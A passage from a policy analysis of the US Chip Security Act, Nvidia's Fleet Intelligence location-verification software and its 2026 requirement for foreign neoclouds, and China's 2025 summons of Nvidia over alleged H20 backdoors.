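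The owner's lack of choice may matter less if the check cannot stop the chip, because buyers of controlled chips already accept conditions. An export licence can restrict who uses a chip and where, and the owner cannot opt out of those restrictions after delivery. A disclosed location check would make it easier to enforce the restriction on where the chip is used. It would still be an extra burden on honest owners, who would have to allow its messages through a firewall and explain any failures. But they would have agreed to it before paying, unlike the driver in Reber's example, who seems to learn about the dealer's remote control only when the brake comes on.

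Supporters also face a problem. They reassure buyers that the owner would control the software, but a smuggler who controls the software can turn it off. The scheme works only if turning it off has consequences, for example if somebody has to report a chip that stops responding. The owner would then control whether the chip responded, but not how an investigator interpreted a missing response. That is a reasonable arrangement, but it gives the owner less control than a phone user has over "find my phone".

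The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the Act, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms designed into the chip, which would probably need significant further research. It replies that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This is plausible, but an attacker who had automated the deception for one chip might be able to repeat it on the next thousand with much less effort.

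Supporters therefore have to accept a trade-off, because the software version avoids Reber's objection to permanent hardware but gives weaker protection against a capable smuggler. If smugglers learned to defeat it, Commerce's later studies might recommend something built into the chip, and Reber's objection would apply again. The June text sensibly limits the first round of rules to features that need no physical changes, but buyers cannot be sure that later rounds would have the same limit.

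Nvidia no longer treats location software as optional for all its customers. In December 2025 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the company's location feature would be an optional update. Nvidia has said since 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must use it. The company can therefore no longer object in principle to compulsory location software, though it can still object to a government mandate or to one that covers more customers.

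### Trust in American chips

Reber warns that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". O'Grady makes the same argument about location checks, saying that concerns about privacy, security and control over data could lead countries to look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones, and gradually reduce American chipmakers' market share. A March 2026 Dataquest article makes a similar prediction and argues that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead. Transformer notes the irony that a measure meant to protect American technology could make Huawei, the Chinese chip designer and phone maker, a more attractive supplier.

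This argument could be right even if the check is safe, because a foreign government might refuse American chips that it wrongly believed contained a backdoor. Explaining how pings work might not change its mind, so the engineering replies do not settle the matter. Clipper is a fair precedent because customers did reject it. According to O'Grady, only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

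However, a company that wants to train a large AI model has fewer alternatives than Clipper's potential customers, who could easily buy other encryption or do without. In 2025 Transformer described Chinese competitors as far behind American ones in quality and scale, and CAIS Action Fund says that China lacks the capacity to meet world demand. While that remains true, many buyers will accept conditions they dislike. But this argument is less secure than supporters suggest, because it depends on buyers lacking alternatives and will weaken as Chinese chips improve.

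CAIS Action Fund's main reply is that the alternatives would damage trust more. If Washington can't tell where chips go, it can block sales to every region with a smuggling problem, which makes the United States look like an unreliable supplier and encourages investment in Chinese chips. Or it can keep allowing sales and let smugglers take a share. Verification would allow more sales to honest buyers in those regions. In a March 2026 letter, Senator Tom Cotton's office similarly told the Commerce Department that "no tool is foolproof" but that new checks would help companies open new markets. The office also asked Commerce to start carrying out some of the bill's provisions before Congress had passed it.

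A data centre in Malaysia that had struggled to get a licence might well prefer a chip that reports its rough location to no chip at all. But this depends on Commerce relaxing its controls, which the June text does not require. A buyer who already has reliable access would get nothing in return for the extra check. If Congress wants the promise of larger markets to persuade foreign customers, it could write a firmer promise into the Act.

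On privacy, CAIS Action Fund argues that data-centre operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, which could reveal when a company is training a model, and that Nvidia promotes such monitoring to its customers. A rough location reveals less than that, but the comparison leaves out who receives the information. An operator that monitors its own machines may not want to send any data about them to a supplier that must answer to the US government.

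Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds will test the trust argument, because it affects the kind of customer that critics expect to leave. IANS reports that the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, so those customers will know that American officials may see the results. If they keep buying, it will be harder to argue that a similar legal requirement would drive them away. It is too early to know whether they will, and most of the evidence on lost sales concerns China, where buyers have also faced restrictions from the American and Chinese governments.

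Dataquest's alternative, a better-funded BIS, would impose no new requirements on foreign buyers, and Congress could adopt it regardless of what it decided about tracking. But additional inspectors would still need a way to choose which of several hundred thousand chips to inspect. The extra funding and the location checks would be more useful together than either alone.

### Whether the checks are feasible

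In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, Semiconductor Industry Association president John Neuffer opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He called the proposed features complex and costly, and said that rushing to legislate them could undermine trust in American chips. Neuffer was speaking for all the association's members, including Nvidia.

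According to Transformer, the association, the technology lobby group TechNet and others had already written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 to request a review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. CAIS Action Fund says the groups also asked in the letter for the technology to be validated at global scale first. It calls this a "Catch-22" because the associations opposed the deployment that would produce the evidence.

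That reply is only half right. A system can't be tested worldwide without being deployed, but Commerce could run a large pilot with willing data centres in several countries, measure how often lawful chips failed, and then write the rules. Google or another big cloud company could test the method on tens of thousands of its own chips. Such a pilot would have answered much of the "untested" objection, and there was time to run one between July 2025 and December 2026. The June text gives Commerce 210 days to assess the available mechanisms before proposing any rules, which partly meets the industry's request.

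The claim that this is "infeasible" is harder to defend. The Foundation for American Innovation quotes the makers of the H100 prototype as saying that a small team of generalist software engineers built it in a few weeks. Independent technical experts told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology for tracking chips after sale was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's products. Three weeks after Neuffer's statement, the House committee approved a version of the bill that accepts on-site audits, which need no on-chip mechanism.

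O'Grady says that an owner can easily fake a location that the machine reports or that a checker infers from the layout of the network. Methods based on delay are harder to fool, but he considers them complex and often unreliable for finding a precise position. Supporters can mostly accept this, because they only need to show that a chip is not in China, which is hardest near the country's borders.

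His argument that location alone reveals little about use is stronger. A server in Singapore might belong to Google or Microsoft, or to a Chinese shell company training a model, and it would pass the same location check in either case.

O'Grady expects chip security mechanisms to need extra components, power and processing, and warns that even a slight slowdown matters across a large data centre. That could be true of new hardware, but a ping-based check would barely slow a GPU. A GPU that answered 20 pings an hour, and did no other work for the 5 milliseconds each reply might take, would lose a tenth of a second per hour, or about 0.003% of its time.

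Nvidia may privately agree that the checks are feasible. Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview published on 12 November 2026, that company representatives had said they could implement the Act's tracking measures. He said they responded to the subject of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's summary of the interview reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes Foster as acknowledging that "they never put anything in writing".

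Foster's account is one person's memory of private conversations, and he sponsors the bill it supports. But he designed computer chips as a physicist, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood a technical answer. Nvidia's public statements and actions also make his account believable. The company has acknowledged that its GPUs can collect the necessary data, according to Transformer, and it has since built and deployed software that can verify location.

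CAIS Action Fund goes further and quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". This conflicts slightly with MIT Technology Review's judgement that the private remarks went beyond anything the company had said publicly. The difference may be small, since a feature can be feasible to develop without Nvidia being ready to implement everything in the Act. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds, announced 18 days after the Foster interview, is better evidence that it considers the technology feasible than any of these remarks, because a company is unlikely to make customers use a tool it considers infeasible.

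None of this shows that the checks would work well against people trying to defeat them. Foster's account is about whether Nvidia could build the feature, and he told the magazine he had not asked why the company was not adopting such tools voluntarily. The industry association also represents companies whose chips may lack the security features in Nvidia's latest models. So it is still fair to call a worldwide system "untested", and Commerce would be wise to treat its first year of results as a trial.

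Foster has also said that he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year, which would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and verify those licences before a chip could connect. That bill would be much closer to what Reber attacked in the 2025 post, so Nvidia could apply the post's arguments to it.

### Whether there is diversion to prevent

Jensen Huang argued that smuggling is rare, a claim Reber's post does not make. In Taiwan in May 2025, the month members of Congress introduced the Act, he told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." If that had been right, the Act would have burdened honest owners for almost no benefit. The Wire China presented the bill as Congress's demand that he prove his claim.

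| Date | Setting | Huang's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Remarks to reporters in Taiwan | There is no evidence of any diversion of AI chips |
| 1 December 2026 | Closed questioning by House members | He often does not know or does not recall |
| 3 December 2026 | Written statement to the Senate Banking Committee | Diversion is unacceptable, and no company can stop smuggling alone |
| 3 December 2026 | Answers to senators | Smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he does not believe that Megaspeed diverted any |

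There was already evidence of smuggling in May 2025. Transformer points to vendors openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market and to three men whom Singapore had charged with fraud, reportedly in connection with smuggled chips. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators asked the Commerce Department to pause and review Nvidia's export licences, and contrasted Huang's remark with a report that GPU shipments to Malaysia had risen by 3,400%. That figure is weaker evidence than the others, because Malaysia was also building many lawful data centres. In November 2025 American prosecutors brought charges over chips allegedly shipped to China through Thailand and Malaysia. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China (2025), said the case showed that the Act was urgently needed.

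Huang answered questions from House members for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he had lost his earlier certainty and mostly said he did not know or recall. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that two days later he told Tim Scott, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips".

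When Elizabeth Warren challenged him over Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no evidence of diversion, he replied, "It was not a lie", and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His 2025 remark was about any diversion at all, so his belief about one customer, even if correct, would not make that remark accurate.

Huang now distinguishes between smugglers and Nvidia's customers. He said he had "great confidence" that the company's customers do not send chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. Both statements could be true if the diversion happens after a server maker or distributor resells the chips.

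If the smugglers are later buyers rather than Nvidia's direct customers, Nvidia's checks on its own customers would miss them. A location check would be more useful because it applies to the chip no matter who has bought it since. If some direct customers are dishonest, it would help to find them too. Huang's defence of his customers is therefore a poor argument against the Act, and in his written statement he comes close to arguing for something like it. He told the committee that smuggling was too complex for any company to stop alone, that government and industry had to work together, and that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect it.

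His emphasis on what Nvidia believed may also matter legally. Under the export rules that the senators' letter cites, knowledge of a violation is broader than belief. It includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, which investigators can infer from a person's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A chipmaker that collected location data could not later deny having it, which may be one reason to prefer not to collect it. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that Nvidia may be afraid of what a check would find. There is no direct evidence of that motive, and Nvidia's decision to require some customers to use location software counts against it.

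Even with the existence of smuggling settled, critics can still argue that the Act would cost too much for what it would achieve. CNAS's central estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which CAIS Action Fund values at $5 billion to $7 billion. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimate for running the landmark servers is $12.5 million a year. If location checks had prevented 1% of that year's smuggling, they would have kept 1,400 chips worth $50 million to $70 million out of China. This comparison leaves out the cost of investigating false alarms and any sales lost to distrust, and a chip's price is only a rough guide to the harm its diversion causes. Even so, the checks would only have to prevent a small share of smuggling to be worth the cost of the servers.

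## Nvidia's own tracking software, from optional to required

In December 2025, four months after David Reber's post against built-in controls, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Reuters, which first reported the news in a story carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, said Nvidia had been demonstrating the software privately for months and that customers could choose whether to install it. An Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as other internet-based services can.

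Nvidia published its own account the next day, presenting the product as a maintenance tool that data-centre operators would use to notice surges in power use, overheating and failing parts. It did not mention smuggling, export controls or the timing of replies, and it mentioned location only as a way to group machines on a dashboard. Nvidia also wrote that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". This is consistent with the Reuters story, because the tracking is in software that the customer adds later.

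Both descriptions are fair, because an operator needs a list of its GPUs to maintain them and an export inspector could use the same list. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that an optional tool might do little against smugglers. A company that planned to ship its chips to China would not install it.

Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence, free to customers with its data-centre GPUs (Converge Digest, 2026). The cloud companies Lambda and IREN had already tried it. On a product page, Nvidia calls what seems to be the same service GPU Health.

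### What the software collects

To use Fleet Intelligence, the customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server, and the agent sends data to a service that Nvidia hosts, according to Nvidia's *Troubleshooting*. To enrol a server, the customer creates a token on Nvidia's website and gives it to the agent. The server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.

The agent reads the GPUs' condition through Nvidia's existing management software. It also reads the state of the server around them, including its memory, disks, network and operating system, as Nvidia's *Architecture* explains. The default schedule in Nvidia's *Configuration* has three main cycles:

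| Data | Default interval | Use in finding a diverted chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health data, such as temperature, power use and errors | 1 minute | Shows that the server is still running and connected |
| Inventory of the server and its GPUs | 1 hour | Shows which chips the server contains |
| Attestation | 24 hours | Confirms that the GPUs are genuine, on models that support it |

The customer can change all three intervals. The agent should use less than 1% of a server's CPU capacity and 500 megabytes of memory, so it is unlikely to slow an AI data centre noticeably.

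The inventory report matters most for export controls. For each server, it can include the GPUs' serial numbers, the network addresses, the driver and firmware versions, and the latest attestation result, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*. It also has fields for country, region, city, latitude and longitude.

Nvidia explains that, for the daily attestation, the agent sends the GPU's signed measurements to a separate Nvidia service, which checks them and returns a pass or fail. The result appears on the customer's dashboard. The exchange includes a new random number each time so that a customer cannot reuse an old result, but the exchange does not show where the GPU is.

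Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence for its Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* show that version 1.4 added some Ada Lovelace models and the older Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Attestation still works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*.

For an H100 or A100, the service therefore has to rely on serial numbers that software on the customer's own server reports. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia has published the agent's source code and a dishonest owner could alter it to keep reporting the serial numbers of chips it had already sold. With a Blackwell chip, this deception would fail at the next attestation because the owner would no longer have a GPU that could sign the measurements. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was examining options for the older generations.

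### How the service might work out a location

Nvidia lists the location fields on its reference page for the inventory report but does not explain there how the service fills them in. The service could time replies, as the Nvidia official described to Reuters, or look up where the server's public network address is registered, since the report also records that address.

The technical documentation contains little evidence that Nvidia uses timing to check location. The configuration page has settings for how often the agent sends health data, takes inventory and runs attestation, but none for a timed location check. The release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 do not list such a check as a new feature either. Version 1.5 added measurements of the delay between the agent and Nvidia's service, but Nvidia described them as a way to monitor performance. Nvidia may still be timing replies at its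 own end, which would not need a setting in the agent.

The difference matters against a smuggler. Suppose a company in Singapore secretly moves a server of Blackwell GPUs to Shenzhen, keeps the agent running and routes its traffic through a computer left in Singapore. The agent has a standard setting for this kind of relay, called a proxy, because many lawful data centres use one for security. The GPUs would pass attestation because they are genuine, and an address lookup would still place the server in Singapore.

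A well-designed timing check would not make that mistake. Shenzhen is too far away for the GPU to sign a fresh challenge and return it to a landmark in Singapore within, say, 4 milliseconds. But Nvidia would have to time a reply that only the GPU could produce. If it timed an ordinary network message, the computer in Singapore could answer for the GPU in time.

Fleet Intelligence already has much of what such a check needs, because the GPU signs its measurements and the exchange includes a random number. Nvidia would also have to place servers near its customers and time a short signed reply. Preparing a full attestation report probably takes too long for the timing to set a tight limit on distance, so a separate, simpler exchange would work better.

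Some of the location information on the dashboard comes from the customer. Operators can sort servers into "compute zones", and Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the zone is a label the customer gives the agent during enrolment. Nvidia's older user guide describes zones as groups of machines in similar locations, such as one data centre or country, but a customer could label a server "Kuala Lumpur" wherever it was. An inspector should therefore give the label no more weight than any other statement by the owner.

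### What a signed report proves

Customers can download an inventory report with Nvidia's cryptographic signature, which anyone can check with free software and a public key. Nvidia recommends these reports for audits, regulatory compliance and supply-chain checks. An inspector could use them instead of relying on the data centre's own spreadsheet.

The signature proves that Nvidia's service produced the report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the information in it is correct. If the service looked up the address of a proxy in Singapore, Nvidia would sign a report that placed the server in Singapore.

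The customer can also limit a report to certain dates, compute zones or groups of servers. A company with 1,000 servers could hand over a genuine signed report covering only 900 of them. To notice the other 100, the inspector would need an independent list of what the company had bought. Nvidia could compile that list more easily than BIS because it has the sales records, although chips that passed through a server maker or distributor would be harder to trace.

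The service does keep some evidence when servers disappear. It records when each server last made contact, and its inventory reports still list servers removed from the dashboard, with the date of removal. If a company's records showed 200 servers leaving the system on the same weekend, an inspector could ask why. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change that period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia did not set a minimum retention period when it announced that some customers would have to use the software.

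### Who sees the data, and whether Nvidia can stop a chip

The customer sees its own fleet on the dashboard and decides whether to give anyone a report. Tenants, the businesses that rent the machines, can also receive alerts about the GPUs they use. Nvidia holds all the data on its own service and says it will collect anonymous data about faults across all customers to help predict failures.

When Nvidia announced the new requirement, it described customers using the tool for BIS audits, which suggests that BIS would get its information from customers. But since Nvidia hosts the records, BIS could presumably also ask Nvidia for them. Nvidia did not say in the announcement whether it would tell customers before handing over their data, which a foreign neocloud would need to know. This may be especially awkward in countries that restrict the transfer of data abroad. The June text of the Chip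 Security Act would require Commerce to explain how companies could comply in such countries, but Nvidia's private requirement includes no similar commitment.

Nvidia has been much clearer about remote control. It told Reuters that the software gave it no way to control or act on a customer's systems, and that no feature in its GPUs let Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. The agent only reads data, and a failed attestation changes a status on the dashboard. Fleet Intelligence therefore provides a form of location verification without a kill switch.

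Customers can check part of this themselves by reading the agent's source code, or by having it write a sample of its data to a file to see what it would send. Nvidia is far less open about its firmware. Installing the agent requires administrator rights, so a later version could in principle do more than read data. But the customer would have to install that version, and outside researchers could examine the code first. Researchers can't inspect the service on Nvidia's side in the same way.

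### The requirement of 30 November 2026

By November 2026, Congress was investigating Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company with roughly 50,000 GPUs that Nvidia's survey had not accounted for. On 17 November, Nvidia created a board committee, advised by outside experts, to oversee its export-control compliance. Less than two weeks later, it announced wider changes, including a new chief compliance officer and a national security team.

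Nvidia said in the announcement that it "will require Fleet Intelligence" for neoclouds outside the United States. It described the software as a secure tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, though a year earlier it had presented it as a maintenance tool. Nvidia also said it would keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia had apparently already begun using this kind of pressure. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A provider could have refused and given up that status. Under the new policy, a provider that refuses might get no chips at all, though Nvidia did not say so explicitly.

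According to the announcement, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the number is growing. That is a respectable start for a product released six months earlier, but a small share of the GPUs Nvidia has sold. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025. Nvidia's own cloud has hundreds of thousands, most of which the figure apparently excludes.

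By a rough and deliberately low estimate, Nvidia sold about 1.3 million AI chips in the year to January 2025. Its $17 billion of sales in China that year were 13% of its revenue, so its total revenue was about $130 billion. The estimate assumes that only half of that came from AI chips and that each sold for $50,000, the top of the range implied by CAIS Action Fund's valuation of smuggled chips. On that estimate, 100,000 GPUs would be less than 8% of the chips Nvidia sold that year.

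The figure also does not show how well the software covers the places where smuggling happens. Nvidia did not say how many of the 100,000 GPUs are outside the United States, how many belong to neoclouds or how many can use attestation. If most of the GPUs are in American data centres, the software has so far done little of what Nvidia now wants it to do.

### What Nvidia left open

Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and did not say whether it covers chips that customers already own. It can easily bind new customers by putting the condition in their contracts, but a neocloud that bought its chips in 2024 never agreed to it. Nvidia could still refuse to sell that neocloud more chips, a threat that would matter much more to a growing company than to one that already had all the chips it wanted.

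A requirement limited to new sales would miss every chip already abroad, including any that Megaspeed still holds, and would take years to reach most of the market. Nvidia could fix much of this by requiring customers to enroll their whole fleet before they can buy more chips.

Nvidia also named no penalty for a customer that switches the software off. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, this takes one command, which deletes the agent's credentials and stops it from sending data until someone re-enrols it. The customer can also leave the agent running but turn off its inventory or attestation checks. The GPUs keep working in either case.

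So the software will be useful only if somebody follows up when a server stops reporting. Nvidia can see when a server last made contact, but it has not said how long a server may go without contact, who would ask the customer about it, or whether it would tell BIS. Many servers will stop reporting for innocent reasons, but if Nvidia waited 30 days before asking, a smuggler would have plenty of time to get a server to China and sell it.

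Some customers will have good reasons not to connect. For sites without network access, the agent can save its data to files for a set period. An inspector could read the serial numbers in those files but could not use them to check the chips' location through the network. Nvidia did not say whether air-gapped neoclouds would get an exemption or more frequent visits.

The term "non-US Neocloud" also leaves some borderline cases, because it might depend on where a company has its headquarters or on where it keeps its chips. An American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia would be outside the requirement on the first reading but might be inside it on the second. Martin gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois firm that partners with Nvidia and has set up a regional hub in Malaysia. Congress is worried about that region, but Nvidia has not explained how the rule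 would treat an American company operating there.

The requirement does not cover the large American cloud companies, or universities, banks and other businesses that buy chips for their own use. The most serious gap is that it also leaves out distributors and server makers, because a front company that plans to relabel a shipment and send it straight to China does not need to pose as a neocloud.

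The new requirement would have covered Megaspeed, the neocloud in one of the two largest alleged smuggling cases. In the other, the Supermicro case, the accused worked for a server maker, so Fleet Intelligence would have helped only if a neocloud that was meant to receive the servers had been expected to enrol them, and if Nvidia had noticed that they never appeared.

### What Huang said in December

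Huang had dismissed reports of smuggling in 2025 as "tall tales", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. He revealed little when he answered House members' questions in a closed session on 1 December 2026, but two days later his written statement to the Senate Banking Committee cited Fleet Intelligence as part of Nvidia's effort to detect smuggling. CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarised him as also promising to "get to the bottom of" the scandal.

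Huang said that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips. Fleet Intelligence would have given Nvidia a daily record of the GPUs that Megaspeed had connected, so Nvidia would not have depended on a survey. But Megaspeed could have chosen not to connect those chips. Nvidia would still have had to compare the record with its sales and act on any difference, much as it did when Megaspeed resisted its questions.

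Huang's reported answers were mostly about past smuggling, and his praise for Fleet Intelligence was not an endorsement of the Chip Security Act. Nvidia's announcement three days earlier is better evidence of its position. In it, the company supported efforts in Congress to pass a law authorising the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access, but its paragraph on smuggling said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration. Nvidia apparently chose not to endorse mandatory location checks.

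Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, asked in his opening remarks whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript. He did not name Fleet Intelligence, but his question applies to it because Nvidia would use its own software to check its customers and would decide for itself how to respond to the results.

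### How the requirement compares with the Act

| | Nvidia's requirement | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Nvidia's only | Advanced data-centre chips from any company under US export rules |
| Buyers | Neoclouds outside the United States | Foreign buyers generally, with methods that can vary by region and company |
| Method | Fleet Intelligence, plus Nvidia's checks at customers' sites | Audits or inventories, company attestations, ping-based checks, or others that Commerce accepts |
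| Start | No date announced | Final rules due one year after enactment |
| Telling BIS about a missing chip | No duty announced | Commerce may require it |
| Penalty | None announced | Penalties under US export law |
| Who can relax it | Nvidia | Commerce, within limits that Congress sets |

In some ways Nvidia's requirement goes further than the Act. Commerce could satisfy the June text with an annual audit, whereas Fleet Intelligence takes an inventory every hour. Nvidia could begin at once, while the Act's final rules might not arrive until the end of 2027. If Nvidia includes existing customers, its requirement would also cover chips that the Act would not cover until somebody exported or transferred them again. The software reports the city and the serial numbers, whereas the Act mainly requires confirmation that a chip is not in China or another restricted country.

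Nvidia's requirement covers far less than Commerce's rules could. Commerce could apply its rules to a bank in Dubai or a distributor in Singapore, and to chips from AMD. A smuggler could avoid Nvidia's software by buying through a company that is not a neocloud, or by buying a competitor's chips.

The lack of independent enforcement is a bigger weakness. Nvidia earns money from the customers it would have to investigate, and a contract lets it make exceptions without explaining them to anyone. It has strong reasons to be strict now, while Congress is examining its sales and prosecutors are pursuing smugglers. But if that scrutiny fades, Nvidia could easily drop the requirement. A buyer that broke Commerce Department rules would instead face a government agency with legal powers and no financial stake in the sale.

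The June text accepts inventories as a way to comply, so a neocloud could give BIS signed Fleet Intelligence reports as part of an audit. Nvidia would have to show that the software times replies from the GPU itself for it to count as a ping-based check. An IP address lookup that a proxy can fool should not meet the June text's standard for other methods either.

However, Nvidia's requirement is an inadequate substitute for the Act. It is most likely to help with honest neoclouds, which can use it to clear themselves quickly and leave investigators more time for everyone else. To evade it, a dishonest neocloud would have to keep its chips out of the system or forge their locations, and Nvidia has not yet shown that it would detect either.

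### Whether it fits Nvidia's principle of consent

In August 2025, Reber defended software that customers know about and control, and called such features optional. The December 2025 version of Fleet Intelligence fit that description. Customers chose to install it, could inspect the agent, and could remove it at any time.

Under the new requirement, neoclouds will still know that the software is there and the command to switch it off will still work, but they will have much less choice about running it. If Nvidia cuts off sales to anyone who uses that command, customers control the software only in a technical sense. Refusing is much harder for an existing customer with thousands of Nvidia GPUs and years of work built around them than for a new buyer, who can read the terms and go elsewhere.

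The requirement is still very different from the remote shut-off that Reber attacked. It contradicts the earlier description of the software as "optional", but, at least for future sales, it is compatible with his demand that users know about and agree to what runs on their machines.

A neocloud agrees to the software, but the tenants who rent its GPUs may not know that the agent sends their power use and utilisation to Nvidia every minute. Those figures do not reveal a tenant's data, but they could show when the tenant was training a large model. The agent's settings let Nvidia's customers stop sending performance measurements while keeping the inventory and attestation running. Nvidia has not announced which settings it will require. If it required only the inventory and attestation, neoclouds could keep their tenants' usage patterns private and still give BIS the information it needs for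 an audit.

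## China's accusation that the H20 could be tracked and shut down

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over the H20 and raised the possibility that outsiders could track the chip and switch it off. This was sixteen months before Nvidia made location software compulsory for some customers. Nvidia had made the H20 for China to fit US export limits. The Trump administration had let the company resume H20 sales about two weeks before the summons, according to an Associated Press story carried by CTV News.

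### What the notice alleged

The CAC published a short notice on its website, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates. In it, the regulator wrote that:

- serious security issues had recently come to light in Nvidia's computing chips;
- US lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to include tracking and location features;
- US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" were already mature;
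- Nvidia had to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold to China, and submit supporting materials.

The CAC wrote that Nvidia's technology for tracking and shutting down chips was mature. It did not write that the H20 contained this technology, and its wording could also describe a prototype that Nvidia had never shipped.

English-language accounts blurred this difference. On 7 August, the American security technologist Bruce Schneier quoted a news report that said the experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking" (*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Xinhua, China's state news agency, was more careful. Its English version, carried in Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), described the security risks as "alleged".

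The CAC did not name the American experts. The German technology site heise could not identify them and knew of no confirmation that Nvidia had mature technology of this kind (*"Sophisticated" backdoors*, which also contains a second translation of the notice). The closest public match is probably a May 2025 Reuters story about Bill Foster's planned bill. In it, independent experts said tracking technology was readily available, but Reuters described preventing chips from starting up as technically harder. If the CAC was relying on that story, its claim about tracking was fair, but it exaggerated the ability to shut chips down.

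Researchers in Washington had also published papers with detailed designs for locks on AI chips. A Chinese official who read them could reasonably have concluded that influential Americans wanted a remote shut-off and thought Nvidia could build one. But the papers were proposals, and none reported finding such a lock in a chip on sale.

### What the CAC could do to Nvidia

Geopolitechs explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, each of which lets officials who find a significant risk summon the people responsible and order them to address it. The articles on summonses cover network operators and organisations that process data, so they do not clearly fit a company that sells chips for its customers to run.

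Another article of the Cybersecurity Law applies more directly because it covers suppliers that fail to fix or disclose security defects in their products. The maximum fine for a company was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000, which was roughly Nvidia's average sales in China every two minutes in its previous financial year.

A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much bigger threat to Nvidia. China's Cybersecurity Review Office can start one if any of its member bodies, which include 13 ministries, thinks a product may affect national security and a Communist Party commission approves. The CAC opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. A cybersecurity association with official backing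 called for a review of Intel's products, but by July 2025 the government had taken no substantial action.

When the CAC summoned Nvidia, Chinese officials had not yet mentioned a review. Geopolitechs thought Nvidia had a decent chance of satisfying the regulator, partly because trade relations were improving, but that a review would become more likely if Washington kept pushing for location checks.

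China's Ministry of State Security had already warned on social media on 21 July that foreign makers of chips, smart devices and software might build in backdoors. It said a manufacturer could use a signal to turn on a camera or microphone, or to collect data and send it back. Those examples fit a phone or laptop better than a data-centre GPU, which has no camera or microphone. The ministry suggested that people in sensitive jobs use Chinese chips and operating systems.

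This advice is consistent with a real fear of backdoors, but also with a policy of promoting Chinese suppliers, since a security warning could steer buyers to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, whether or not the H20 was safe. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese scepticism about the H20 had also grown because two members of Trump's cabinet, Scott Bessent and Howard Lutnick, had publicly called it a "fourth-generation" chip and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth.

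### Nvidia's replies

Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. It told the Associated Press that it did not have backdoors in its chips "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". A spokesperson made the same denial in an email to the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a Chinese newspaper.

On 5 August Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, the post by its security chief David Reber, in both English and Chinese. The company needed to convince Chinese customers that its chips contained no hidden controls, and to persuade American policymakers that chips should not have them. The Chinese version let customers there read the denial directly instead of relying on their government's account. The post also put Nvidia on record in both countries as opposing a feature that some American lawmakers wanted.

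In its first reply, Nvidia denied only backdoors, which are deliberate. The CAC had also asked about vulnerabilities, which are usually mistakes. GPUs and their software are too complex for any company to credibly claim they have no vulnerabilities, but a firmware flaw could give an attacker the same access as a backdoor.

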